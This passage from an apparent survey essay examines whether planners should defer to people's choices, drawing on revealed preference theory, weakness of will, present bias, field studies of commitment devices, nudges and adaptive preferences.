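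These exclusions are easier to defend as rules for sharing public resources than as accounts of what is good for people. Overvold proposed that a person's well-being depends only on desires that, roughly, involve her own existence. Heathwood objects that this leaves out a parent's hope that her children will do well and a fan's hope that his team will win, even though a win is surely good for the fan. A planner can agree with Heathwood about the parent and still leave her hope out of the total, because the total already includes the children's own interests.

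Sobel raises a different difficulty. If a planner counts only people's own well-being, that may be a poor guide to what matters to them. Someone might rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest than get an important boost to her career. If the planner wants to do something for her sake, it is not obvious why he should help her career rather than save the forest.

Sobel's solution is to let each person decide which of her concerns the planner should count, once she understands how the planner will combine them with everyone else's. He compares this to friends choosing a film. "I'd like us to see this one" can mean that the speaker thinks the group should see it, all things considered, or that she is casting her vote and will accept the result. If Desdemona knew that the planner would compromise between people's wishes, she could state only her wish for cake and leave fairness to the procedure.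 The rain forest's supporter could ask the planner to count her full concern for the forest.

This would be an improvement for survey designers, because many respondents don't know how analysts will use their answers. But Sobel acknowledges that people could exaggerate to get their way. His principle also lets someone put all his weight behind keeping his neighbours out of the park. Sobel also says that the principle doesn't measure well-being.

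### Treating moral choices as preferences like any other

Some economists see no reason to treat moral preferences separately. Robin Hanson's *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* responds to Tyler Cowen's claim that justice and beauty matter in addition to what people want. Hanson argues that if a person's moral choices are consistent, they reveal a ranking that includes everything she values morally. Because people disagree about morality but still have to act, he thinks they can use the ordinary tools of economics to look for deals that give each side more of what it considers right. For example, Ana might support Ben's campaign to protect the lake in return for his support for better treatment of farm animals. Hanson adds that when people negotiate over moral questions, they don't dismiss their own preferences as too confused to count.

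He is right that such deals are possible and that an economist could help people find them. But a deal that gives both sides more of what they think right may not make either better off. Ana and Ben might both pay higher taxes and get nothing for themselves, yet be pleased to have done their duty.

In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that governments should judge policies only by their effects on people's well-being, which they define broadly enough to include anything a person values. If someone has a taste for a principle of fairness, as other people do for art or fine wine, they count satisfying that taste as part of her well-being, but they give the principle itself no further weight.

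This works for people who feel better when they see justice done. It is less convincing for a committed person, who by Sen's definition doesn't act for the sake of her own welfare. Kaplow and Shavell can define well-being to include her conviction, but then the term covers everything she would choose, and one can no longer tell from a rise in her well-being whether her life is going better. Convictions also differ from tastes in whether removing them would help. A wine lover whose doctor forbids alcohol might welcome a pill that removed the craving, but someone who objects to torture would not think a pill that removed her objection had solved any part of the problem.

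### What people would choose and what they expect to make them happier

How often people's choices depart from their own good is partly an empirical question. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. The researchers described 13 situations, each with two options. Most respondents said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Others at first answered only one question, so that the researchers could check whether asking both affected the answers.

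The answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The table gives some of the percentages for people who answered both questions. The student figures leave out people who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option / second option | Group | Chose the first, expected the second to make them happier | Chose the second, expected the first to make them happier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free apple / free orange | Students | 2 | 3 |
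| Friend's birthday dinner, as promised / concert | Students | 15 | 7 |
| Report a hit-and-run / drive on to a concert | Patients | 7 | 12 |
| $140,000 job with less sleep / $80,000 job with more | Students | 23 | 1 |
| Dull internship that helps a career / interesting one that doesn't | Students | 35 | 3 |

The dinner and hit-and-run scenarios are the clearest tests of moral motives. In the student version of the dinner scenario, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that they had promised to attend a close friend's 21st birthday dinner and then won front-row seats to see their favourite musician that night. More students said they would give up happiness to keep the promise than to break it. In the hit-and-run scenario, the respondent is on the way to a concert and is the only witness when a truck damages a parked car and drives off. More respondents said they would give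 up happiness to drive on than to stay. Some people evidently sacrifice happiness to do the right thing, but these surveys found much larger departures from expected happiness when money or a career was at stake.

The students also said how each option would affect 11 other parts of life. Their own expected happiness predicted their choices best by far. Other predictors included sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. Across all the scenarios, expected happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 measures raised this to 41 per cent. For the internships, adding them raised it from 24 to 37 per cent.

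Benjamin and colleagues found that the mismatches were smaller when different people answered the two questions. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. But only 7 per cent of students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake.

These results give some support to economists who treat choices as evidence of well-being, at least for small purchases, but they are less useful for ethical choices. The choices were hypothetical, and well-being may include more than happiness. A student who thinks that keeping promises is part of living well might deny that the dinner was a sacrifice. The list of 11 also had no item for doing what is right. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, a follow-up survey of about 4,600 Americans, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) used a more comprehensive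 list and found that people gave a lot of weight to values, freedoms, family, health and security as well as to happiness.

### Finding out why people would pay

Analysts can learn more about people's motives by asking different questions. Bergstrom imagines a couple who could rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for an extra room of their own and $50 for the other to have one. If an analyst asks what the larger flat is worth to them, each says $150, and the $300 total suggests they should take it. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room they value at $100, and neither is pleased that the other does the same. If the analyst instead asks for the most each would pay if they split the cost equally, each says $100, and they rightly stay where they are.

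Questions about wildlife are often ambiguous in the same way. A typical survey asks for the most a household would pay for a programme to increase the number of whooping cranes by 10 per cent. Respondents may think that the cranes depend on them alone, or that everyone will pay the same tax. Bergstrom expects strongly altruistic people to give a much larger figure in the first case, and thinks analysts need the figure for the second.

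For health and safety, researchers can ask about private and shared benefits separately. Jones-Lee and his colleagues asked British adults what they would pay for a device that protected only the driver of their car, and then for one that protected the passengers too. Economists can also look at what people pay for safer cars or the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. These choices mostly show how much people value their own safety, though a parent who buys a safer car may also want to protect their children.

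Nobody can buy a private share of a lake's existence, so analysts have to rely more on asking people questions. They could ask a resident how much she would pay to protect the lake if she would never learn what happened to it. If her answer drops sharply, she was probably paying for the pleasure of knowing the lake was safe. If it stays the same, she has some other reason, such as a commitment, although on a theory like Heathwood's the lake's survival could still be good for her.

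Another approach is to measure ethical preferences separately. *Citizen preferences and BCA* sets out a model in which people say what they would pay from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position in society they will occupy. Their answers include their concern for others and for how benefits are distributed, and the model gives each person's preference equal weight. The veil stops people from favouring themselves, but their views about a fair society still don't measure their own well-being.

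The county planner could ask residents two questions about the park. The first is how much it would be worth to their own households, and the answers belong in her estimate of benefits. The second is whether the county should build it, and why. If a resident answers that poor children have nowhere to play, the planner can check whether that is true, and other residents can debate it. Neither would be possible if she recorded only how much he would pay.

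## Can people act against their own preferences?

A planner who infers residents' preferences, selfish or ethical, from their choices assumes that people do what they prefer. If preferring something just means choosing it, this assumption is always true. Under that definition, a woman who swears off cigarettes on Sunday and buys a packet on Monday prefers to smoke, whatever she says. But if she can buy the packet while preferring not to, a planner who relies on her purchases may help her do what she is trying to stop doing.

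Suppose that Ana pays $2 to drive to work on the toll road when she could have taken the free road. Her choice might conflict with her preference in at least three ways:

- False belief: she would rather take the free road but wrongly thinks it is closed.
- Duty: she would rather save the money, but the free road runs past a school and she has promised the parents to stay off it.
- Weakness of will: she knows the free road is open, has promised nobody anything, and thinks that, all things considered, she ought to save the $2. She takes the toll road anyway.

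The toll booth collects the same $2 in each case.

### Choices that rest on false beliefs

Almost everyone accepts that a false belief can lead people to choose something other than what they prefer, as it did when Norma picked the wrong box of fruit. The philosopher Francesco Guala imagines two men, Tony and Vincent, who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but mistakenly thinks it is closed. An observer who knows only where they ate would wrongly conclude that Tony prefers Bella Napoli.

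Tony isn't strictly acting against his preference, since he doesn't know he could have what he prefers. But his case is a problem for people who define preferences as patterns of choice. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) separates this definition from two other things economists call revealed preference theory: a set of tools for deriving utility functions from choices, and a rule that economists should use no evidence except choices. Someone can use the tools without accepting the definition.

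Hausman's main argument against the definition is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can work out either from choices alone. He also argues that the definition would make game theory impossible, because in a game people rank outcomes that they never get to choose between. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to lend Ben $50. She would most like to lend it and be repaid, and would least like to lend it and not be repaid. If she expects Ben to repay her, she lends him the money. To explain this, an economist has to know that Ana prefers being repaid to not being repaid, but only Ben chooses between those outcomes. Similarly, voters choose how to mark a ballot because of their preferences about who wins, which none of them can choose.

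A defender could say that Ana's preference is what she would choose if it were up to her. Hausman answers that this describes what she is disposed to do if she believes she has that choice. Such a disposition is already a state of mind, so the defender still relies on mental states.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts part of this criticism. Thoma allows economists to take account of people's beliefs when they describe the options. On this description, Tony chose Bella Napoli from the restaurants he thought were open, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks Vesuvio. But she still treats his preferences as choices and makes no claim about what motivated them. One advantage is that economists can apply the same theory to people who choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long thought, and even to rats and pigeons, as long as their choices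 are consistent.

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Thoma also argues that the preferences in economists' models are about much more specific things than the simple desires mentioned in ordinary explanations, such as wanting some coffee. Someone might drink coffee one morning for the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make these choices consistent, an economist has to describe the options as "coffee on a morning without a meeting" and so on, for every circumstance that might matter. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards such detailed options. She thinks economists do better to treat the preferences in their models as summaries of choices, and to use the summaries to find out about simpler desires. Hausman replies that choices are no more detailed than desires, since all anyone observes is coffee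 on one day and tea on the next.

Beck objects that Thoma's descriptions of options depend on preferences after all. Under Thoma's rule, economists should mention a feature of an option if the person choosing would choose differently if she believed the feature was absent. The obvious reason she would choose differently is that she cares about the feature, so to describe the options correctly, economists already have to know something about what motivates her. Beck also thinks economists can have the advantages of generality without reducing preferences to choices. They can define a preference as whatever internal state plays a certain part in producing choices, and leave psychologists to find out how that state works.

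Another dispute is about whether preferences can explain choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that an explanation can show that many separate choices fit a single pattern, without citing a cause. That may be enough for someone who wants to predict next year's traffic. But a planner who wants to make residents better off has to know why they made their choices, and she can't learn that from the pattern. On Thoma's account, she also needs evidence about what they believed.

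### Duty as one of a person's reasons

In everyday speech, Ana might say she would prefer to take the free road but has to keep her promise. Here "prefer" refers to one consideration that competes with duty. Sen used the word in roughly this way when he wrote that commitment involves counter-preferential choice, meaning that a committed person may choose one thing while preferring another she knows she could have.

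Hausman thinks economists can't use the word like this, because they want to predict what people will do from their preferences, beliefs and constraints. If Ana's promise affects her choice without affecting her preferences, the prediction will fail. Preferences therefore have to be "total comparative evaluations", which rank alternatives by everything the person considers relevant. A ranking of the two roads by cost alone would be partial, and so would a ranking by what Ana owes the parents. Her total ranking combines both considerations and puts the toll road first. On this view she does what she prefers, and the promise is one of her reasons for preferring it. Hausman allows that a total ranking need not be well considered, since it may rest on a whim and change as soon as the person thinks about it.

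Sen claimed that economists use "preference" in two senses, for what makes a person better off and for what she chooses. Hausman rejects both. A woman can prefer that the Republicans win a Senate majority even if she is certain that the result won't affect her own interests, and she doesn't choose who wins.

So far this disagreement is mostly about words. Both writers accept that Ana is somewhat worse off for keeping her promise. Sen would say that her choice does not reveal her preference, and Hausman would say that it reveals her preference but not what is good for her. Either way, the planner shouldn't record the $2 as the value of a faster drive. Hausman's usage makes the theory of choice simpler, but it hides the conflict Ana feels, and he admits that it is a very poor tool for understanding how people deliberate.

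Sen later made the stronger claim that people acting out of commitment may not be pursuing their own goals at all. In one of his examples, an airline passenger is enjoying the sun through her window when the man beside her asks her to lower the shade so he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is silly and that he would be better off doing something else, but she lowers the shade.

The philosopher Philip Pettit finds this claim puzzling, though he accepts that people can adopt other people's goals or change their own out of consideration. If a goal guides what the passenger does, that seems to make it her goal. She may not feel any urge to lower the shade, but she evidently wants to be considerate. Pettit distinguishes felt desires from desires in a broader sense, and Peter and Schmid report that he thinks the standard theory can explain committed action once economists stop confusing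 the two.

Sen argues in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their goals, even when those goals include concern for others. If the passenger's goal were for people to be considerate on aeroplanes, she would refuse the request whenever refusing would shame two other passengers into being considerate. If she instead followed a rule of granting reasonable requests, she would still lower the shade. An economist can write down a ranking that fits this behaviour by putting outcomes in which she herself refuses near the bottom. This keeps the formal theory intact, but the economist has then conceded Sen's point that the passenger isn't simply trying to bring about the state of the world she likes best.

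Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen differently. He accepts that nobody can pursue another individual's goal without making it her own, but argues that some goals are shared and do not break down into the separate goals of the people who share them. A violinist in a quartet can act on the goal that the four of them play the piece well, which is not a private goal that happens to match those of the other three players. Schmid's argument is plausible for quartets and perhaps for citizens of a county, but less convincing for two strangers on a plane, who don't obviously share any goal.

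Whoever is right about goals, the planner needs to be careful about what she infers from what people do. If she counted lowered shades and concluded that passengers like dark cabins, she would be wrong, because many of them lowered the shade only when someone asked. *Private and Public Preferences*, by the economist Timur Kuran, gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. He would evidently rather riot than not, but he may not want a new government. He may just think it dangerous to stay out of it.

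### Doing what one thinks is worse

Hausman's treatment of duty is hard to apply to weakness of will. Ana's promise could count towards her total ranking because it was one of her reasons. But when she is weak-willed, she has already considered all her reasons and concluded that the free road is better.

Socrates thought people could not act against their own preferences, and the English philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar view in the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Hare argued that judgements about what one ought to do are meant to guide conduct, so someone who sincerely thinks "I ought to take the free road" must also accept the command "Let me take the free road". Anyone who sincerely accepts a command obeys it if they can. So a driver who takes the toll road either couldn't help it or didn't sincerely think she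 ought to take the free one. She may only have meant that most people would say she ought to. J. L. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". In his counterexample, he is at dinner in an Oxford college, where the ice-cream dessert has one portion for each guest. He gives in to the temptation to take two, without losing control or snatching at the food.

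The American philosopher Donald Davidson was certain that weakness of will occurs, and in 1970 he tried to explain how. He thought people doubt it because they accept two plausible principles:

- If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do *a* if she intentionally does either.
- If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

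Together these principles imply that nobody freely and intentionally does what she judges to be worse. Davidson kept both principles but distinguished two kinds of judgement. When people weigh their reasons, they reach conclusions of the form "in view of these considerations, *a* is better". Even when the considerations include everything they think relevant, this is still a judgement about what the reasons favour. Concluding that *a* is better, full stop, is a further step. A detective can see that all the evidence so far points to one suspect without concluding that he did it. Davidson's weak-willed person sees that her reasons favour *a* but doesn't take that further step. She does not contradict herself, but she is irrational, because she violates the principle that people should do what they judge best on all the available reasons.

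Most later philosophers think Davidson's account leaves out some real cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it would be best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have reached a final judgment about what is best and acted against it, which Davidson's principles rule out.

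If Sam does exist, one of the principles is false, and it matters to a planner which one. She needs both to infer what people think best from what they choose. The first principle links a person's choice to what he most wants, and the second links what he most wants to his judgement. Alfred Mele rejects the second. He argues that the strength of a desire may not match how highly a person rates its object, for instance because a reward close at hand attracts him more than he thinks it should. If Mele is right, Sam's drinking shows what he most wants but not what he thinks is best for him. A planner who defers to Sam because he is the best judge of his own good then can't infer his judgement from his choices.

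When a person's judgement conflicts with their desires, a decision-maker shouldn't assume that the judgement is wiser. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand his friend Jim over to the slave-catchers but can't bring himself to do it. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always believed that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but she discounts this whenever she thinks it over. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Others reply that Emily still reasons badly, since she ignores her own conclusion. Both views may be right, because a friend who wants the best for Emily can think that she reasoned badly and still be glad she left.

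It is unclear whether Hausman should say that Sam acts against his preference. If a total evaluation is whatever ranking guides a person's choices, Sam prefers to drink. If it is a judgement about which option is better, he acts against his preference. Hausman can accept the second description, because he regards the assumption that preferences determine choices as an idealisation. He also says that the standard model is uninformative when we want to know how desire, intention and self-command interact. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. They can define the word either way, but that would not settle how often people do what they think is worse, or what anyone who chooses on their behalf should do about it.

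### A smoker who ranks things differently at night

Economists usually study weakness of will with a simpler model called present bias, in which people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose smoking a cigarette tomorrow will give a woman 6 units of pleasure and do 10 units of harm to her health a day later. She gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to anything later.

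| When she considers it | Pleasure | Cost | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The night before | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| When she could light up | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| With equal weight at all times | 6 | 10 | −4 |

The night before, the pleasure of smoking and its harm both lie in the future, so she halves both and prefers not to smoke. When the time comes, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so she smokes. In this model she always follows her preference at the moment, even when it conflicts with the one she had the night before. A decision-maker who wants to satisfy her preferences has to choose between the two.

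If the woman knows herself well, she would give up something worth almost 2 the night before to have someone lock the cigarettes away. If she wrongly expects to resist, she will see no point in doing this. Her failure to have them locked away is therefore poor evidence that she is happy with her smoking.

One argument for serving the smoker's earlier preference is that from a distance she treats the pleasure and the illness alike. She halves both, so she compares 3 with 5, the same proportion as 6 to 10. When she lights up, she discounts only the illness, merely because it comes a day later. If she agrees that a day's delay doesn't make an illness less bad, she has a reason of her own to distrust the later preference. A weaker argument is that she wants to abstain on every day before the cigarette and will wish she had on the day after. The number of days carries little weight by itself,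 because she feels the pleasure only while smoking, and people who don't share a pleasure easily undervalue it.

This argument depends on the numbers in the table being right, and we can't confirm them from her choices. Suppose instead that the illness lowers her welfare by 5 and that she never discounts anything. Her only mistake is to underestimate the pleasure of smoking. The night before, she expects it to be worth 3, when it will be worth 6. She would then value the cigarette at 3 − 5 = −2 in the evening and at 6 − 5 = 1 when she could smoke it, as before. But smoking would now leave her better off by 1 instead of worse off by 4. Bernheim raised this possibility about people who plan to save and then spend. His rule ranks options only where the choices that merit deference agree, so it would rank neither smoking nor abstaining above the other unless somebody could show that one of the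 choices was a mistake.

A doctor can look for evidence of such a mistake by asking the woman, on the day after she smokes, how the illness compares with the pleasure, and by repeating the question after many cigarettes. Someone who has smoked for twenty years is unlikely to underestimate the pleasure every evening. The doctor could also ask whether the delay matters to the woman in itself. If the answers favour abstaining, the doctor has a good reason to help her carry out her plan, and a better one than the fact that the plan came first or that doctors approve of it.

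### Gym contracts, phone limits and smokers' deposits

The best-known field evidence comes from *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, in which Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. In a separate survey, gym users expected to go 9.5 times a month. On average, members who cancelled did so more than two months after their last visit.

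Some gym members may have chosen the monthly contract to encourage themselves, since it made each extra visit free. The survey suggests that many were too optimistic about how often they would go. If so, the contracts show that people mispredict what they will do, but not that they act against their preferences when they skip the gym. A man who stays on the sofa may prefer the sofa every time and have been wrong to expect otherwise. The slow cancellations are harder to explain this way, because by then he knew he wasn't going. He may have kept meaning to cancel tomorrow, or he may have forgotten.

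Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) tested self-control more directly in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave a random group an app that let them set daily time limits on other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits reduced use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Based on a model in which the preferences people have in advance are the ones that count, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Clicks include the choices these people were trying to limit, so a ranking system that learns from clicks learns from those choices too.

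Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered a savings account to smokers in the Philippines. Those who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave their money to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the account accepted it, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. The account gave smokers nothing they couldn't have had by saving and quitting on their own, except a penalty for failing. Those who accepted it probably expected to be tempted and hoped the penalty would help them resist.

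Later research has made the demand for such penalties harder to interpret. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. Participants could exchange an unconditional payment for one they would receive only if they went to the gym often enough. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But the researchers also offered a payment that people would receive only if they stayed away often enough, and about half of those who accepted the first kind of contract also accepted this kind. Few people can be struggling both to exercise more and to exercise less, so some must have misjudged the contracts or agreed for other reasons. Signing up for a penalty is therefore weak evidence that a person has a problem with self-control.

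In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger (2020) let customers of two grocery delivery programmes choose food in advance and then change their choices at delivery. Many did, and around half accepted an offer to commit themselves to their earlier choices. Those who accepted tended to be people whose choices had been more consistent. A government that relies on voluntary restrictions may therefore miss many of the people who most need them.

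### Changing one's mind

People who seem to act against their preferences might just have changed their minds. A man who joins a gym in January but prefers to stay home in March has different preferences at different times. Nobody would call him weak-willed for planning to have steak and then ordering fish. On this reading, economists who say he acted against his preferences are favoring his January preference and treating his March one as a failing.

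This reading fits the gym visits fairly well. It fits the phone limits less well, because someone who expects to learn something new tomorrow has a reason to keep her options open. A person who restricts herself in advance seems to expect a change that she already thinks is for the worse. But that doesn't prove her later preference is a lapse. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates. Because he expects to lose his ideals in middle age, he signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. When he is older, he may sincerely and thoughtfully want the land back. He signed the document to overrule a later self who would disagree with him, and his wife has to decide which of the two to obey.

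On the philosopher Richard Holton's view, which Dodd discusses in *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, people are typically weak-willed when they fail to act on their intentions, not when they act against their judgement about what is best. But this is weakness only if they revise an intention that they should not have revised. A smoker who resolves to quit and gives up at the first craving is weak-willed, because she made the resolution to withstand cravings. If she gives up because she learns that she has a month to live, she has sensibly changed her mind.

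This matches how people talk, but it means that a planner can't tell who is weak-willed just by watching. Two smokers may both resolve to quit and then both buy cigarettes a week later. To call one of them weak-willed, the planner has to judge whether that smoker had a good enough reason to reconsider. The planner can ask, and often the smoker will admit that there wasn't one. If the smoker insists that there was, the planner has to decide whether to believe it.

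## Do preferences exist before the decision-maker acts?

A smoker who resolves to quit and then buys cigarettes has a preference each time, even if the two conflict. In other cases, people may have no preference until somebody asks them to choose, and how they encounter the choice then helps to form one. A decision-maker may then have no existing preferences to follow.

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put the food in some order, and she could put first what she thinks would make customers best off, choose the order at random, try to make customers as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. Someone who dislikes paternalism would favour the last option. But what customers choose depends on the order, so the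 director can't use their choices to set it. Sunstein and Thaler write that if the arrangement has a large effect, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist".

They make this claim only about a limited range of options. A customer may have no settled preference between apples and cake but still prefer both to cold liver, wherever the liver is placed in the line. A cafeteria that served healthy food that tasted terrible would soon lose customers to its competitors.

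The way options are arranged also affects choices when the stakes are high. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, describe Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's study of an American workplace pension plan. Initial enrolment was 49 per cent when new employees had to sign up, and 86 per cent when the employer enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. An employer could avoid setting a default by making everyone choose, but other researchers found that this produces an enrolment rate between the two.

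The pension figures are weaker evidence of missing preferences than they seem. Even when they have to sign up, most employees eventually join plans to which their employer contributes. Many of those who hadn't joined at first may have wanted to but lost the form. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that a planner who is unsure which rule is better could pick the one that fewest people opt out of. But inertia makes people stick with any default, so a low number of opt-outs proves little by itself. The fact that far more people take the trouble to join than to leave is better evidence of what they want.

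Sunstein and Thaler report that people are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 per cent are dead. Inertia can't explain this effect, and doctors are susceptible to it too. A doctor who wants to follow her patient's preference has to describe the operation somehow, and her description may determine whether the patient agrees.

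### Constructing a preference on the spot

Many psychologists think people often construct their preferences when they have to express them. The psychologist Paul Slovic quotes a story about three baseball umpires in *The Construction of Preference*. The first calls pitches as he sees them and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences best fits the third umpire's view.

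Much of that research concerns pairs of bets like the following, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Each chip was worth 25 cents.

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | −24 chips (1 in 12) | 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 79 chips (2 in 12) | −5 chips (10 in 12) | 9 chips |

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when Slovic and Lichtenstein asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Their choices and their prices therefore imply opposite preferences.

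Slovic thinks these reversals happen because each question draws attention to a different feature of the bets. In his account, people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people who choose between the bets focus more on the odds. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes that are harder to translate into a price, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

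The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that such reversals came from badly designed experiments, but the reversals persisted in their own experiments, which used special incentives and other safeguards. Other economists eliminated them in experimental markets where people made the same choices repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Practice may have uncovered preferences people already had, or people may have learned to construct consistent ones. Either way, practice is little help with decisions about a bridge or a major operation, which most people make only once.

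Bernheim finds it more convincing that people construct their preferences when they need them than that they carry a complete ranking in their heads. He says he may be troubled by a financial setback, pleased by the taste of a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He weighs these things only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on what the situation brings to mind. Consistent choices may show only that he weighs things similarly each time. He therefore calls "true preferences" a fiction and gives up the premise that coherent, stable preferences govern people's judgements.

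A decision-maker can still defer to people's choices if their preferences don't exist before he acts, because a judgement can have authority without existing in advance. Courts accept a jury's verdict even though it doesn't exist until the jury has deliberated, but they would not accept it if the prosecutor had picked the jurors. Similarly, a cafeteria director who puts the cake first to sell more of it can't defend herself by saying that her customers chose cake.

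If customers understand the food and still choose according to its position, their choices conflict, and Bernheim's method ranks neither apples nor cake above the other. The director then needs another standard. She could ask customers which arrangement they would like, since someone with no settled ranking of the food may still prefer to see the fruit first. Sunstein and Thaler would have her choose the order she thinks is best for customers and leave them free to take something else.

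### Preferences that adapt to what people can have

Circumstances can also shape preferences over a lifetime, long before anyone presents a choice. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls a preference formed this way an adaptive preference. If only satisfied preferences matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster asks why people's wants should decide what is just if the available options have already shaped those wants.

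The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and a planner who corrects preferences could let him taste one. But if the fox knows the grapes are sweet and no longer likes them, better information would not change his preference, so a planner who counts informed preferences would still leave him without grapes.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people unconsciously adapt their preferences to escape the discomfort of wanting what they can't get. Other writers use the term "adaptive preferences" more broadly, to cover anyone who is more satisfied than her circumstances warrant. Amartya Sen discussed a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with hardly any of the widows, who were among the most deprived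 people in the region. Martha Nussbaum described undernourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water and showed no anger about their conditions until a government programme taught them that they could expect better.

A planner who asked these women how much they would pay for a well might have concluded that they hardly wanted one. If she then spent the money where people complained more, her policy would keep the women's expectations low, which would in turn seem to justify the policy. Sen and Nussbaum hoped to avoid this by measuring capabilities instead.

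However, adjusting to one's options can also be reasonable. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational, and thinks the test is whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it. A man who gives up hope of playing professional football at thirty and comes to love coaching has adapted to what he can have, and few people would say he should have stayed frustrated. It may not matter that he can't explain how the change happened, since most people can't explain how they came to like coffee either. Ben Colburn claims that preferences formed through covert influences are defective, but in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner argues that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with them.

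The philosopher Serene Khader warned in 2011 that outsiders often mistake people who are making the best of bad options for people who have stopped wanting better ones. For example, a woman who eats after her husband may know that she would like more food, but may be keeping the peace with the only person who can support her children. An official who treats her choice as a symptom of oppression insults her and overlooks what would help, such as an income of her own.

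*Disability, rationality, and justice* offers a way to take this objection seriously without accepting every report of satisfaction at face value. It distinguishes adaptive preferences that are a bad guide to a person's own interests from those that are a bad guide to just policy. Only the first kind is irrational. The women without clean water may have been sensible not to spend their days longing for it. A government can accept this and still refuse to treat their contentment as a reason to build the well somewhere else, especially if they expect so little because it neglected them.

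### Counting earlier or later preferences

If a decision can change what people want, an instruction to satisfy their preferences as far as possible is incomplete. Suppose a county can build a park on its flood plain or run a cheap publicity campaign that makes residents proud of the plain as it is. Before the county acts, residents rate the park at 8 out of 10 and the empty plain at 2. Building the park would not change these ratings, but the campaign would raise the rating of the empty plain to 9.

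| | Rating before | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Build the park | 8 | 8 |
| Run the campaign | 2 | 9 |

A planner who counts the earlier ratings builds the park. One who counts the later ratings runs the campaign, and in general she will look for ways to make residents easy to please. She could give the earlier ratings a weight of *w* and the later ones 1 − *w*:

Park = 8

Campaign = 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

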